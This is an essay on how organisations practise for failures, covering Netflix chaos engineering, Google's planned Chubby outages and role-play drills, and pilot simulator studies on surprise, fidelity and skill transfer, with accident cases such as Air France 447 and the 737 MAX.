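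The platform stops an experiment automatically if it harms too many customers. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data lagged by about five minutes, which was too slow, so engineers built a feed that lagged by only seconds. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work to deal with surprises. All running experiments together may affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic from one region to another.

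Netflix experiments on its live service because it cannot reproduce the whole system elsewhere, and some failures arise only when programs interact. In one such failure, a cache (a store of recent answers) saved a temporary error and returned it to everyone who asked. In one experiment, engineers delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. All the workers in the program calling it were soon waiting for replies, leaving none for new requests. The engineers fixed this by making the program give up sooner.

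Even a well-run experiment can miss serious faults. If a brand of television that accounts for 0.2 percent of viewing stopped working completely, the affected group would start only 0.2 percent fewer videos, which engineers could easily mistake for normal variation. The tool can also imitate only some kinds of failure. In one experiment, the system coped well when a service returned errors, but the tool could not imitate an incident at Netflix in which all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them.

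### From game days to Chaos Monkey

In the early 2000s, Amazon began running game days, which are scheduled sessions in which a team responds to a deliberately caused or staged outage. Jesse Robbins, who designed the programme, had trained as a firefighter. Amazon would tell staff months ahead that it was going to lose a data centre, but not which one or exactly when, to give teams time to remove weak points. The organisers then switched off a real facility and left staff to respond. In one exercise, they staged a fire to a minute-by-minute script and phoned operations staff while posing as employees at the building.

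Game days tested people and software together, but Netflix wanted something it could run far more often. *The Antifragile Organization*, an article about Netflix's methods, compares game days to fire drills and explains that Netflix wanted failure to be a "nonevent" instead. Its best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, randomly selects some of the virtual machines (rented servers) that serve customers every hour during the working day and shuts them down. Netflix introduced such tools first in a test environment, then on services whose owners volunteered, and finally on every service whose owner had not opted out.

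Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers, changed how engineers wrote software. By 2017, according to Basiri and colleagues, all Netflix engineers routinely designed their services to survive the loss of a server. However, the tool gives the people on call almost no practice in dealing with failure. It can email a service's owner about each shutdown, but *The Antifragile Organization* reports that most owners leave this option off because the shutdowns do no noticeable harm. Facebook's automated drain tests had a similar effect.

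Larger or subtler faults took more human work. Chaos Gorilla disables a whole group of servers in one location, and Netflix at first ran it by hand because the software could not yet rebalance the load safely. Latency Monkey slows replies. A slow server is harder to deal with than a failed one because it still answers some requests and may look healthy. By 2017 Netflix also held a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, in which it simulated losing an entire Amazon region and moved customers elsewhere.

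When Netflix released its experiment platform, it expected teams to design their own experiments. In 2019 Basiri and colleagues reported that only a few teams used it regularly, even after the platform's builders offered to help. So the builders wrote software that generates experiments automatically, starting with the most important connections between services and skipping any it classes as unsafe. These experiments revealed badly chosen time limits and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought.

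Automation also moved diagnosis to the platform team. A false alarm would have damaged the service owners' trust in that team, so one of its members had to investigate each apparent weakness, work that Basiri and colleagues call "time-consuming and tedious". But at Netflix the engineers who write a service also get up at night when it breaks, so they needed this diagnostic practice more than the platform team did. Netflix could have given them some of the unexplained results to diagnose and had the platform team check their answers.

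### Google's planned outages of Chubby

Google's programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate their work, for example by agreeing which of several copies is in charge. The global version of Chubby, which runs from several regions at once, hardly ever failed, so other teams came to assume that it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways that users could see.

Google solved the problem of users relying too heavily on Chubby by making it less reliable. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on setting targets for service performance, explains that users come to depend on the reliability they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. Google therefore gives Chubby an availability target and tries not to exceed it by much. If real failures have not pushed Chubby below its target in a given quarter, engineers take it down on purpose.

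A service with an availability target of 99.9 percent over a 90-day quarter may be down for about 130 minutes. If real failures have used up only 20, engineers could switch it off for an hour and still meet the target. When Google deliberately shuts down Chubby, its lock service, a team that has recently made its own service depend on Chubby soon discovers the mistake, and Google can end the outage whenever it likes.

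The chapter notes that fault injection has a different purpose, though it can also help to set expectations. A Netflix experiment tests whether the system will survive a fault and stops if customers suffer. Google already expects some services to fail when Chubby goes down, and wants their owners to notice and change them. The engineers who switch Chubby off know what is wrong, so they get no practice in diagnosis, though teams whose services break may get some as a side effect.

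Organisations can come to depend on an automated checker in the same way. If it is always available, managers may set staffing levels and deadlines that are workable only with it. A planned outage would reveal this dependence even if all staff had kept their skills.

### The Wheel of Misfortune

Google also runs exercises mainly to train people. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how the company prepares site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, to go on call, which means answering alerts. One exercise, the Wheel of Misfortune, works like a role-playing game, and many teams hold it every week.

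A game master picks a main on-call engineer and a backup, then announces an alert. The trainees work without real equipment. They say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what happens. If they ask to see a graph of errors, for example, the game master describes it. If they need help from another team, the game master plays that team.

The trainees have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause, with their colleagues watching. The scenario may come from an old outage that newer staff never saw, or involve a feature that Google has not yet launched, so even experienced engineers cannot rely on memory. Barry, a Google engineer who gave a talk on these games, recommends giving trainees enough context and matching the stress to what each can handle.

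After the game, the group discusses what happened. The rules in *Wheel of Misfortune*, a published version of the game, end with a debrief on what people learned. *A role-playing game for incident management training* describes a team that works through two incidents in about an hour each month. The team then practises explaining the failure in a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for what caused an outage without trying to punish anyone.

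The game needs few resources and can cover almost any failure, but the game master may make it too easy. Google advises game masters to steer people away from false leads when necessary. This keeps the session moving, but nobody steers responders in a real outage, where recognising a false lead is often the hardest part.

Kitchen Soap's *Training Organizational Resilience in Escalating Situations* (2011), a blog post on web operations, argues that game days mostly test equipment under controlled conditions and put much less mental strain on people than a real outage does. The post passes on researchers' advice for designing harder exercises. One suggestion is to start with a problem that looks familiar, then have it depart from the pattern, with weaker clues, to see whether the team holds on to its first explanation. Another is to flood the team with new warnings that tempt people to change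 their diagnosis each time.

The Michigan pipeline controllers fell into the first of these traps. A game master could easily recreate it by describing the usual signs of an overloaded database, then adding one reading that an overload cannot explain.

### Breaking real systems for practice

A spoken exercise cannot show whether someone can carry out a repair. At Qualtrics, a survey software company, three engineers struggled in a practice incident because restarting a service in the live environment works differently from restarting it on their development machines. All three worked on the problem at once, and their communication broke down. The company later designed another exercise to practise the different roles in a major incident.

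Google recommends letting trainees repair a real system before they go on call. A team can take one copy of its service out of live use, send it artificial traffic, and have an experienced engineer break it. Google's search engineers also hold a quarterly exercise in which they gradually disable a group of servers. Before each step, they predict what will happen and explain why, and afterwards they compare their predictions with the results. Bainbridge thought operators needed this kind of hands-on learning. The exercise also uncovers new bugs.

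In another Google class, engineers imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared on a cruise. They must work out how the service operates without help, by tracing a request through it. Once they find one route into the system, the instructors challenge them to find others they overlooked. The method should help with unfamiliar systems, whereas rehearsing a fixed list of faults may not.

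van Winkel and Lipinski (2024), in *Get Your Non-SREs Oncall Ready!*, describe how Google extended this training to engineers outside its reliability teams, who outnumber the SREs by at least ten to one. Groups of three take charge of a small photo service that runs on Google's real systems. Software breaks it on purpose and sends them an alert, and they have to find the fault and limit the damage. There is no teacher. Another student acts as assistant, with a description of the solution and a video of an expert carrying it out.

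To save time, the designers cut three and a half hours of preparatory classes down to a short video. They listed the steps needed to fix each fault and left out everything else. Trainees therefore learn in advance which facts matter, whereas an engineer in a real outage has to work that out. The drills may be better at teaching people to use the tools than to investigate.

In the feedback survey, positive responses exceeded negative ones by 95 percentage points. Where they could measure it, van Winkel and Lipinski found a "similar time to mitigation" (the time trainees took to limit the damage), but they do not say what they compared it with. If it was the original course, the result suggests that Google could remove the teacher without slowing trainees down in the exercise. It would not show that either course makes people faster in real outages.

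Google acknowledges in its training chapter that real outages always teach more than hypothetical ones. New engineers therefore also receive copies of live alerts and watch a colleague respond. Some teams later reverse the roles, with the experienced engineer following along to help if needed. This arrangement depends on a steady supply of ordinary incidents. If AI agents take over the routine ones, newcomers will have fewer easy cases to learn from, and their first real incident is more likely to be one that the agent could not solve. Practice incidents would then have to provide this early experience.

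### What the surveys and reviews can establish

There is much better evidence that these exercises find software faults than that they improve human response. Two recent reviews reflect this emphasis on software. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), which has the same title as the Netflix engineers' paper, reviews academic and practitioners' writing on definitions, tools and platforms, and how researchers evaluate their methods. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) examines how well fault injection works in the software release process. Its sources often discuss defining normal service and forming a hypothesis, but fewer discuss experimenting on the live system. That matters for training because a fault in a test environment will seldom alert the people on call.

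DORA, a research group, surveys software teams to find links between companies' practices and their results. Google Cloud's summary of the 2019 survey lists disaster-recovery testing among the practices that can improve software delivery, along with cloud computing and a culture in which people feel safe to speak up. One of the researchers told New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that only 40 percent of organisations tested their recovery every year. But companies choose whether to test, and those that do may differ in many other ways. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), the best-performing teams were 24 times more likely than the worst to meet all five parts of a standard definition of cloud computing. With differences that large, it is hard to tell how much recovery testing contributes.

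The answers also come from the teams themselves. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes statements about availability, such as whether respondents knew how available their service had been and whether it had well-defined targets. A team could truthfully agree with both even if its service was often down.

In its own survey, Gremlin, which sells fault-injection tools, lists higher availability and faster detection and repair of faults among the results of fault-injection experiments. These are the relevant outcomes, but Gremlin has an interest in finding them, and companies that had bad experiences with fault injection are less likely to respond. The survey also has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the experiments from that of other improvements, such as better monitoring.

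Average repair time can be a misleading measure of engineers' skill, even when it is recorded accurately. Suppose a company has ten outages a month. Eight are simple and take 10 minutes each to fix, and two are difficult and take two hours each, so the average is 32 minutes. Fault injection then helps engineers prevent six of the simple ones. The average rises to 65 minutes, although nobody has become slower and total downtime has fallen from 320 minutes to 260. Automatic repair can have the opposite effect, shortening outages while engineers' skills fade. To find out whether practice has improved diagnosis, a company would do better to time its engineers on the same kind of unfamiliar staged fault before and after the practice, and compare them with a group that has not had it.

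## How realistic an exercise has to be

An engineer who finds the cause of a staged fault in half an hour may take much longer with a real one if the exercise left out whatever makes real faults hard to diagnose. Realism costs money, so organisers need to know which details matter for the skill they want people to practise.

Fidelity has four parts, which can vary independently. Equipment fidelity is how closely the controls and displays match the real ones in layout and feel. Behavioural fidelity is whether the simulated system responds to faults and commands as the real one would. Mental fidelity is whether trainees have to notice, interpret and decide the same things as at work. The last part is how closely the exercise matches working conditions, including surprise, fatigue, the stakes and the ordinary hours that usually come before a fault.

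Google's Wheel of Misfortune uses no equipment, but its players have to ask for evidence and reason from it much as they would on call. The Three Mile Island operators practised in a simulated control room built by Babcock & Wilcox, but the simulator could not show pressuriser level rising while coolant pressure fell, as happened in the 1979 accident.

### Crude devices and accurate ones

A colleague with a script can run an exercise in fault diagnosis, because the trainee mainly needs the right readings, the freedom to ask for others, and results that follow from their actions. Practising hand flying takes a more realistic device, because the pilot uses the effect of each correction to judge the size and timing of the next. If the device responds too slowly, or its controls are too light, the trainee learns corrections that are wrong for the real aircraft. This is why Bainbridge thought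 that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process but that fast reactions required a close replica.

Research on simulator motion tests the second half of that claim. A full-flight simulator stands on legs that tilt and shake the cockpit to imitate an aircraft's movement. If fast control needs a device that is accurate in every respect, pilots who train without motion should fly worse. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes several studies that found little difference. In 1990, a US Navy training centre reported on five experiments and found no significant effect of motion on later performance. A 2005 meta-analysis examined 11 studies and could include seven; the others gave too little information. Motion had an average advantage of 0.16 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero with so few studies.

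Judith Bürki-Cohen, an engineering psychologist at the US Department of Transportation, reached a similar conclusion from her own experiments, which tested pilots in a simulator with motion as a stand-in for the aircraft. In *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, she reports no practically relevant benefit from the motion platforms that airlines use, at least for ordinary manoeuvres. Pilots consistently prefer simulators that move, according to O'Malley et al. (2016), but this preference does not show that they learn more.

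These studies compared no motion with imperfect motion, since a platform with short legs cannot reproduce a long acceleration. They also kept the other feedback that pilots use. Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Go point out in *Training Value of a Fixed-Base Flight Simulator with a Dynamic Seat* that pilots sense an aircraft's movement in several ways, so a simulator may need to stimulate only some of them. In a 1985 experiment at Ohio State University, pressure from the seat alone led people to control a device just as they did when their whole body moved. Bainbridge's claim therefore seems right if "accurate" means accurate in the feedback people use to time their corrections. A pilot can get most of that feedback from the instruments, the view and the feel of the controls.

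Researchers at the University of Illinois had three groups of pilots practise instrument flying for six months, one in an aircraft, one in a conventional ground trainer and one on a personal computer with flight controls. A fourth group did not practise. In a check flight afterwards, the computer group did about as well as the aircraft group and better than the group that had not practised. Instrument flying depends on reading dials and following procedures, and a small aircraft gives the pilot time to correct mistakes, so the result is only weak evidence about training pilots to recover a jet from a stall.

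### Surprise

People in a drill know that something is about to go wrong, so surprise is the condition that exercises most easily leave out. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes surprise from startle. Startle is a rapid bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and perceives, and it forces them to rethink the situation. It can build slowly, and it can also occur when an expected event doesn't happen. A search of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 that mentioned surprise and 134 that mentioned startle.

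In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested whether routine training prepares pilots for emergencies they do not expect. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator and faced three events that recurrent training must cover: a stall, a sudden wind change near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on the study, all 18 responded correctly when the events appeared as they did in training. When the events came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They also responded more slowly and differed much more from one another.

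The pilots may have been slow because the event surprised them, or because its signs differed from those they had learned to recognise. Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated these explanations by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice.

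The pilots first practised recovering from stalls and then took two tests. Before one test, the researchers told them that a stall would come when they passed a landmark. Before the other, the researchers said that a new part of the experiment, on sensory illusions, had begun. They then asked each pilot to read a sickness scale beside the throttles just as the stall started. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and half had the unexpected one first. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one. The table shows how many pilots followed each part of the recovery procedure.

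| Part of the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disconnected the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Pushed down firmly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Used the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

No pilot did better when surprised, and 14 did worse. The average response time doubled from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though the sickness scale probably caused some of that delay. Every pilot recovered without coming near a safety limit, and they lost only about 190 feet more height in the unexpected stall. Landman and colleagues had little time to train the pilots, so they could not rule out that full proficiency would protect against surprise. The 747 pilots had practised their emergencies for years and still struggled,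 but the unfamiliar signs may have caused some of their difficulty.

Other simulator research has found similar results. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 studies of rare events, such as another aircraft on the runway, and found that whether pilots expected an event had a large effect on how often they missed it.

### Practising with variety

If surprise makes people worse at a procedure they know, trainers can try to build surprise into practice. The same Dutch group tested this in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs, about 30 minutes in total, to learn to control an aircraft that pulled to one side after an engine or the rudder failed. The simulator combined a jet-style cockpit with the flight behaviour of a small twin-propeller aircraft, which most of the pilots did not know well.

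Instructors told one group of ten pilots which fault was coming and how to deal with it, and the pilots repeated each exercise before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the exercises and varied the wind, the timing and severity of the faults, and the side that failed. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault after the first run of each pair. The varied group took longer to identify several of the faults during practice, so an instructor judging by the practice session might have preferred the predictable method.

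In the test, pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing in that state. Near the ground, adding too much power on the good engine would roll the aircraft out of control. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. At the speed where the risk began, the varied group used an average of 19 percent of full throttle on the good engine and the predictable group 56 percent, a very large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

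The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the faults. The varied group's advantage seems to have come from understanding how power, speed and control affected one another, and these pilots also rated the events as easier to understand. The two groups performed about the same when they met a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to their practice. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no sign that varied practice improves how people handle surprises in general. The test also came shortly after the practice, so the advantage might fade within months. The experiment does show that a team can improve an exercise substantially without buying better equipment.

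### Announced annual drills

Many organisations announce the date and subject of their annual drill, and staff read the procedure the day before. A drill like this can show that the procedure works and that people can follow it once they have been told which one to use, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise the problem and choose a response. If Landman and colleagues had tested only the expected stall, they would have reported that 80 percent of their pilots began correctly, when only 30 percent did so in the unexpected stall.

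Announced drills are still a good way to teach a response for the first time. Bürki-Cohen suggests that error-free repetition may work best for teaching an automatic reaction, while people who have to tell situations apart learn more from trial and error in complex scenarios. A company might therefore teach a recovery procedure in an announced drill in spring, then test it in autumn, telling staff the week but not the hour or the fault.

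Hiding the fault may not be enough, because people in a simulator expect trouble and their guesses become habits. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, pilots in a simulator quickly take the slightest oddity on take-off for an engine failure. Organisers can break this habit by staging faults that look alike at first but need different responses, and by running some sessions in which nothing fails. Even researchers who set out to surprise pilots find it difficult. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes extra surprising scenarios, written because the researchers expected too few pilots to react. Surprise also wears off quickly, so researchers often get only one useful measurement from each person.

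The ordinary work before the fault also has to be realistic. Bürki-Cohen uses the term "simulator mindset" for the way people behave when they know nothing real can happen. Instructors usually have to play every voice on the radio while assessing the crew, and they tend to leave out calls to other aircraft and wait until the crew has finished a task before speaking. Pilots then practise without the interruptions that make them miss things in flight. She recommends realistic radio traffic, wearing the usual headsets and harnesses, and not pausing or resetting the simulator unless essential. Most of these measures cost little, although an uneventful hour before each fault uses staff and simulator time.

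### When the exercise is wrong

Practice can also make people perform worse. Negative training teaches a response that is wrong on the real system, and a realistic simulator can make that response more convincing. In three sets of airline accidents, investigators found problems with the training or the simulators, but their source differed each time.

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew through the turbulent air in its wake. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side several times in about seven seconds. The forces broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that his first rudder input was unnecessary and that the ones that followed caused the accident. The contributing factors it named were the design of the A300's rudder controls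 and American's own course on recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an extreme attitude.

In one simulator exercise on that course, an instructor told the crew they were following a large jet and then made the aircraft roll steeply. The simulator briefly limited the effect of the pilot's controls to make sure the aircraft rolled. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of a wake's effects and led him to associate wakes with aggressive recovery. A captain who had flown with him earlier recalled him using the rudder forcefully in a wake and saying the course had taught him to.

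The main fault was the scenario, which the instructors had made much more violent than the event it represented. The lesson was also at fault for encouraging pilots to use the rudder. The simulator played a smaller part: its controls responded as the trainers had arranged, but it could not show that repeated rudder reversals might break an aircraft. The NTSB said only that the exercise could have influenced the first officer, and nobody can establish what he was thinking.

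Simulators are particularly likely to mislead at the edge of normal flight. According to presentation slides from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, training in these conditions may go beyond the range in which engineers have checked a typical simulator against the aircraft. A crew cannot tell from the cockpit when the simulator has moved from measured behaviour to an estimate.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors at cruising altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

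Airline stall training at the time usually took place at low altitude, where pilots practised adding power at the first warning and losing as little height as possible. At cruising height the engines have little power to spare, so a pilot has to lower the nose and accept a descent. The fault was therefore mainly in the lesson and the choice of scenario. Simulators also reproduced a full stall poorly, and the BEA asked regulators to improve them, but a better simulator would not have helped crews who practised only the start of a stall at low altitude. The BEA also recommended including surprise in training.

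Lost airspeed has confused other crews besides that of flight 447. Cranfield University's *How do pilots prepare for complex flight safety events?* notes that BEA investigators examined 13 other crews that had met similar events. The investigators found little sign that those crews had carried out the first steps of the procedure, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The paper contrasts such events with simple failures that match a checklist, which are easier to recognise because they are typical.

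Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. On each flight, one faulty sensor caused a new automatic system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, and tried to move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel far enough.

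In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that its MAX simulators had not reproduced some flight conditions and said it had corrected their software. The simulators had made the wheel too easy to turn at high speed, so pilots who rehearsed the procedure in them would have come away believing it was easier than it was. A discussion or a computer course could not have conveyed the physical force needed either.

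Still, the simulator error probably mattered less in these accidents than the lack of relevant training. Boeing and regulators had let pilots of the earlier 737 move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator session. Indonesia's investigators found that the manuals and training had left out MCAS, which made the Lion Air crew's task harder. In their interim report, Ethiopia's investigators judged the training on differences between the two models inadequate and recommended that simulators be able to reproduce the sensor failure. An accurate simulator wheel would have helped only if pilots had trained on a scenario that required turning it.

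### Failures nobody has imagined

Each of these crews faced a combination that their training had left out, and no programme can include every combination. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that modern aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They expect the remaining emergencies to become rarer and less alike as automation prevents the common ones. Bainbridge had made the same point about faults that engineers cannot foresee. Trainers have three partial solutions to this problem.

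Incident data help trainers choose realistic scenarios and can correct mistaken ideas about danger. Records of real wake encounters would have shown how little American's exercise resembled them. Before flight 447, airlines had also reported losing airspeed readings in cruise. But incident data can arrive late or incomplete. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft, and a different crew recovered by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Indonesia's investigators found that this crew's written report left out how they had recovered, so the next crew did not know. Even with a full report, trainers could not have built a scenario in a day. The Ethiopian crew flew more than four months later, which was enough time to build a scenario from the first accident, though it would have needed a simulator that accurately reproduced the forces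 on the trim wheel.

Varied scenarios can prepare people for failures related to the ones they have practised. The Dutch pilots handled a new combination of engine and rudder trouble, but varied practice with those faults did not measurably help them with a false airspeed reading. Trainers should therefore vary exercises around each principle that staff need, such as how power affects control, and not expect variety in one area to help in others.

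Hiding the fault lets people practise recognising failures with the scenarios trainers already have, though it adds no new failures to the programme. It is probably the cheapest of the three methods. It stops working once staff learn the pattern, and one pilot told Inside Science that crews can often guess what is coming in the simulator. An organisation can combine the methods by taking a fault from incident data, changing its timing and early signs, and not telling the team what it is.

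Some trainers teach a general response to surprise that does not depend on the fault. For *Startle Effect Management* (2018), Field, Boland and colleagues worked with the airline KLM on a simple technique for crews to use after any unexpected event, and designed a training session around it. Such techniques may give people time to think, but they cannot replace missing knowledge of the system. There is little evidence for most such courses. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Pilot training review* (2017) found many studies that described pilots' problems and recommended training, but far fewer that explained how to design it. The review also listed evaluation of training courses as a gap.

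An organisation can measure how well its exercises cover its real failures. After each failure, someone who did not design the exercises can check whether any session in the past year gave staff practice in recognising it, and whether the early signs in that session were similar. If the answer is usually no, the organisation should change its scenarios before it buys a more realistic simulator.

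## Whether practised skill carries over to real failures

Practising the right fault in an exercise, even with realistic early signs, may not make people any better at handling that fault at work. To find out whether practice carries over, researchers have to test people outside the setting where they practised. Airlines and nuclear plants mostly test staff in the same kind of simulator they train them in, so a pass shows only that someone can do the task in a simulator.

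Even experts can perform very differently in a simulator and on the real equipment. Cross, in *Training Effectiveness Assessment*, describes a US Army test in which 15 highly experienced instructor pilots flew emergency landings in an AH-1 helicopter and then in its simulator. Evaluators rated each landing from 1 (a crash or another clearly unacceptable result) to 7 (the level they expected of an average instructor). Most of the pilots were very good at a standard autorotation, a landing without engine power, in the real helicopter, but none scored above 1 on their first try in the simulator. All of them said the simulator's picture blurred near the ground, and most said its controls responded unrealistically.

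A trainee who learned to land in a simulator with a blurred picture might mainly have learned to cope with the blur. According to Cross, experienced pilots adapt to a simulator's peculiarities within a few attempts. Scores that rise from one annual check to the next may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the simulator.

### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Researchers often express transfer as the amount of real-equipment time that simulator practice saves. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (Y₀ − Yₓ)/X, where Y₀ is the hours a group without simulator practice needs on the real equipment to reach a set standard, and Yₓ is the hours another group needs on it after X hours in the simulator.

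Suppose beginners need 10 hours in an aircraft to reach the standard, but only 7 after 5 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7)/5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour replaced 36 minutes of flying. The simulator group trained for 12 hours in total, two more than the others, but this may still be worthwhile if simulator hours are cheaper or safer. A negative ratio means simulator practice made people slower to learn the real task.

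In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned student pilots at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their flying lessons. They recorded how many hours in the aircraft each student needed to pass the final flight check.

| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours to pass | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
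|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | | |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three hours in the trainer saved more than an hour and a half of flying, but each of the last four saved only about ten minutes. At the university's prices, another trainer hour was worth buying only if it saved at least 0.73 hours in the aircraft, and the saving fell below that between the fourth and fifth hours. A single ratio of flying time saved to simulator time can therefore mislead, because the saving depends on how long people have already used the simulator.

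The averages include only students who passed. Pass rates ranged from 59 to 93 percent, though differences that large could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Povenmire and Roscoe had tested the same type of trainer in 1969, when 11 hours in it saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about 7 in the later experiment. They could not rule out chance here either, but suspected that the instructors had become less enthusiastic about the trainers, which were no longer new and often broke down. If so, the ratio of flying hours saved to trainer hours partly reflects how well people teach with a device.

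The ratio shows how much a simulator helps people learn a skill they lack, but an organisation that has automated a task needs to know whether exercises help people keep a skill they already have. Its staff meet the standard on the day the automated system arrives, so there are no training hours to save. The relevant measures are how far their performance has fallen months later and how well they do on the first attempt. The ratio is a poor guide to first attempts because it counts the hours until a trainee succeeds, regardless of how many times they fail first.

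A simulator could be good for teaching a skill but poor for sustaining it, or the reverse. A crude trainer might be unable to teach a beginner to land but still remind a qualified pilot of the steps in a procedure. Cross warned that his methods, designed for initial training, might not suit training that sustains a skill. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis from medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, but this too is mainly evidence about initial learning.

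### Upset recovery in real aircraft

Gawron and Jones (2002), in *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report*, tested how well 40 airline pilots in their probationary year recovered from upsets in a real aircraft. They used a Learjet with controls modified to respond like an airliner's, and compared five groups of eight pilots. The first group had neither upset training nor aerobatic experience, the second had only aerobatic experience, the third had only classroom and simulator upset training, and the fourth had both. The fifth had learned upset recovery in flight.

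All 40 pilots, including those with no upset training, recovered from an upset caused by a sudden change of wind. Gawron and Jones took this as clear evidence that training works. US airlines already drill their pilots in wind changes, and that practice may have carried over, but the study had no group without it. The pilots did worse in other upsets. Few knew that they could lower a very high nose by banking the aircraft, and very few thought of using more power on one side to stop a roll caused by the rudder or ailerons. Their recovery from stalls caused by ice was also inadequate.

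*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that Gawron found no significant difference among five groups of pilots. This is weak evidence that the simulator training had no effect, because with eight pilots in a group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a very large difference, about one and a half standard deviations. The pilots also had their aerobatic experience before the study, so the groups that differed in that experience may have differed in other ways.

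Rogers and colleagues then ran their own trial for the FAA. They gave student pilots ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours of practice in the desktop program Microsoft Flight Simulator, and compared them with students who had no upset training. In the test, a safety pilot put a real aircraft into an extreme attitude while the student's eyes were closed. The student then opened their eyes and tried to recover.

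In the first round, the researchers tested 28 trained and 30 untrained students. The trained students did better on six of nine measures, such as how firmly they pulled out of a dive, but lost just as much height. The researchers revised the course, partly to encourage larger control movements, and tested 25 trained and 26 untrained students in an aerobatic aircraft. The table shows the average height lost, in feet, and the best result the researchers saw while training their safety pilots.

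| Starting attitude | Trained | Untrained | Best by safety pilots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nose low, upright | 565 | 728 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 331 | 340 | Gained 50 |
| Nose low, inverted | 949 | 1,069 | 350 |
| Nose high, inverted | 382 | 465 | Gained 30 |

Only the two nose-low differences were statistically significant. Rogers and colleagues suggest this is because the simulator behaved much like the real aircraft in fast, nose-low dives but not close to a stall, where nose-high recoveries take place. A pilot who stalls the real aircraft while pulling out of a dive can recover by easing the stick forward a little, but in the simulator the pilot had to push until the aircraft was weightless for a second or two. Skill seems to have carried over where the simulator was accurate, which fits the argument that a device for teaching control has to give correct feedback.

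The trained students averaged 201 flying hours and the others 161, so experience may account for some of their advantage. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of simulator and classroom training. The averages for the nose-low inverted upset leave out the six trained and eight untrained students whose safety pilot had to take over. Even so, the trial shows that a cheap course can improve some real recoveries, though its graduates still perform far worse than people with aerobatic experience. Rogers and colleagues note that airline pilots typically get only about an hour of upset practice in a simulator.

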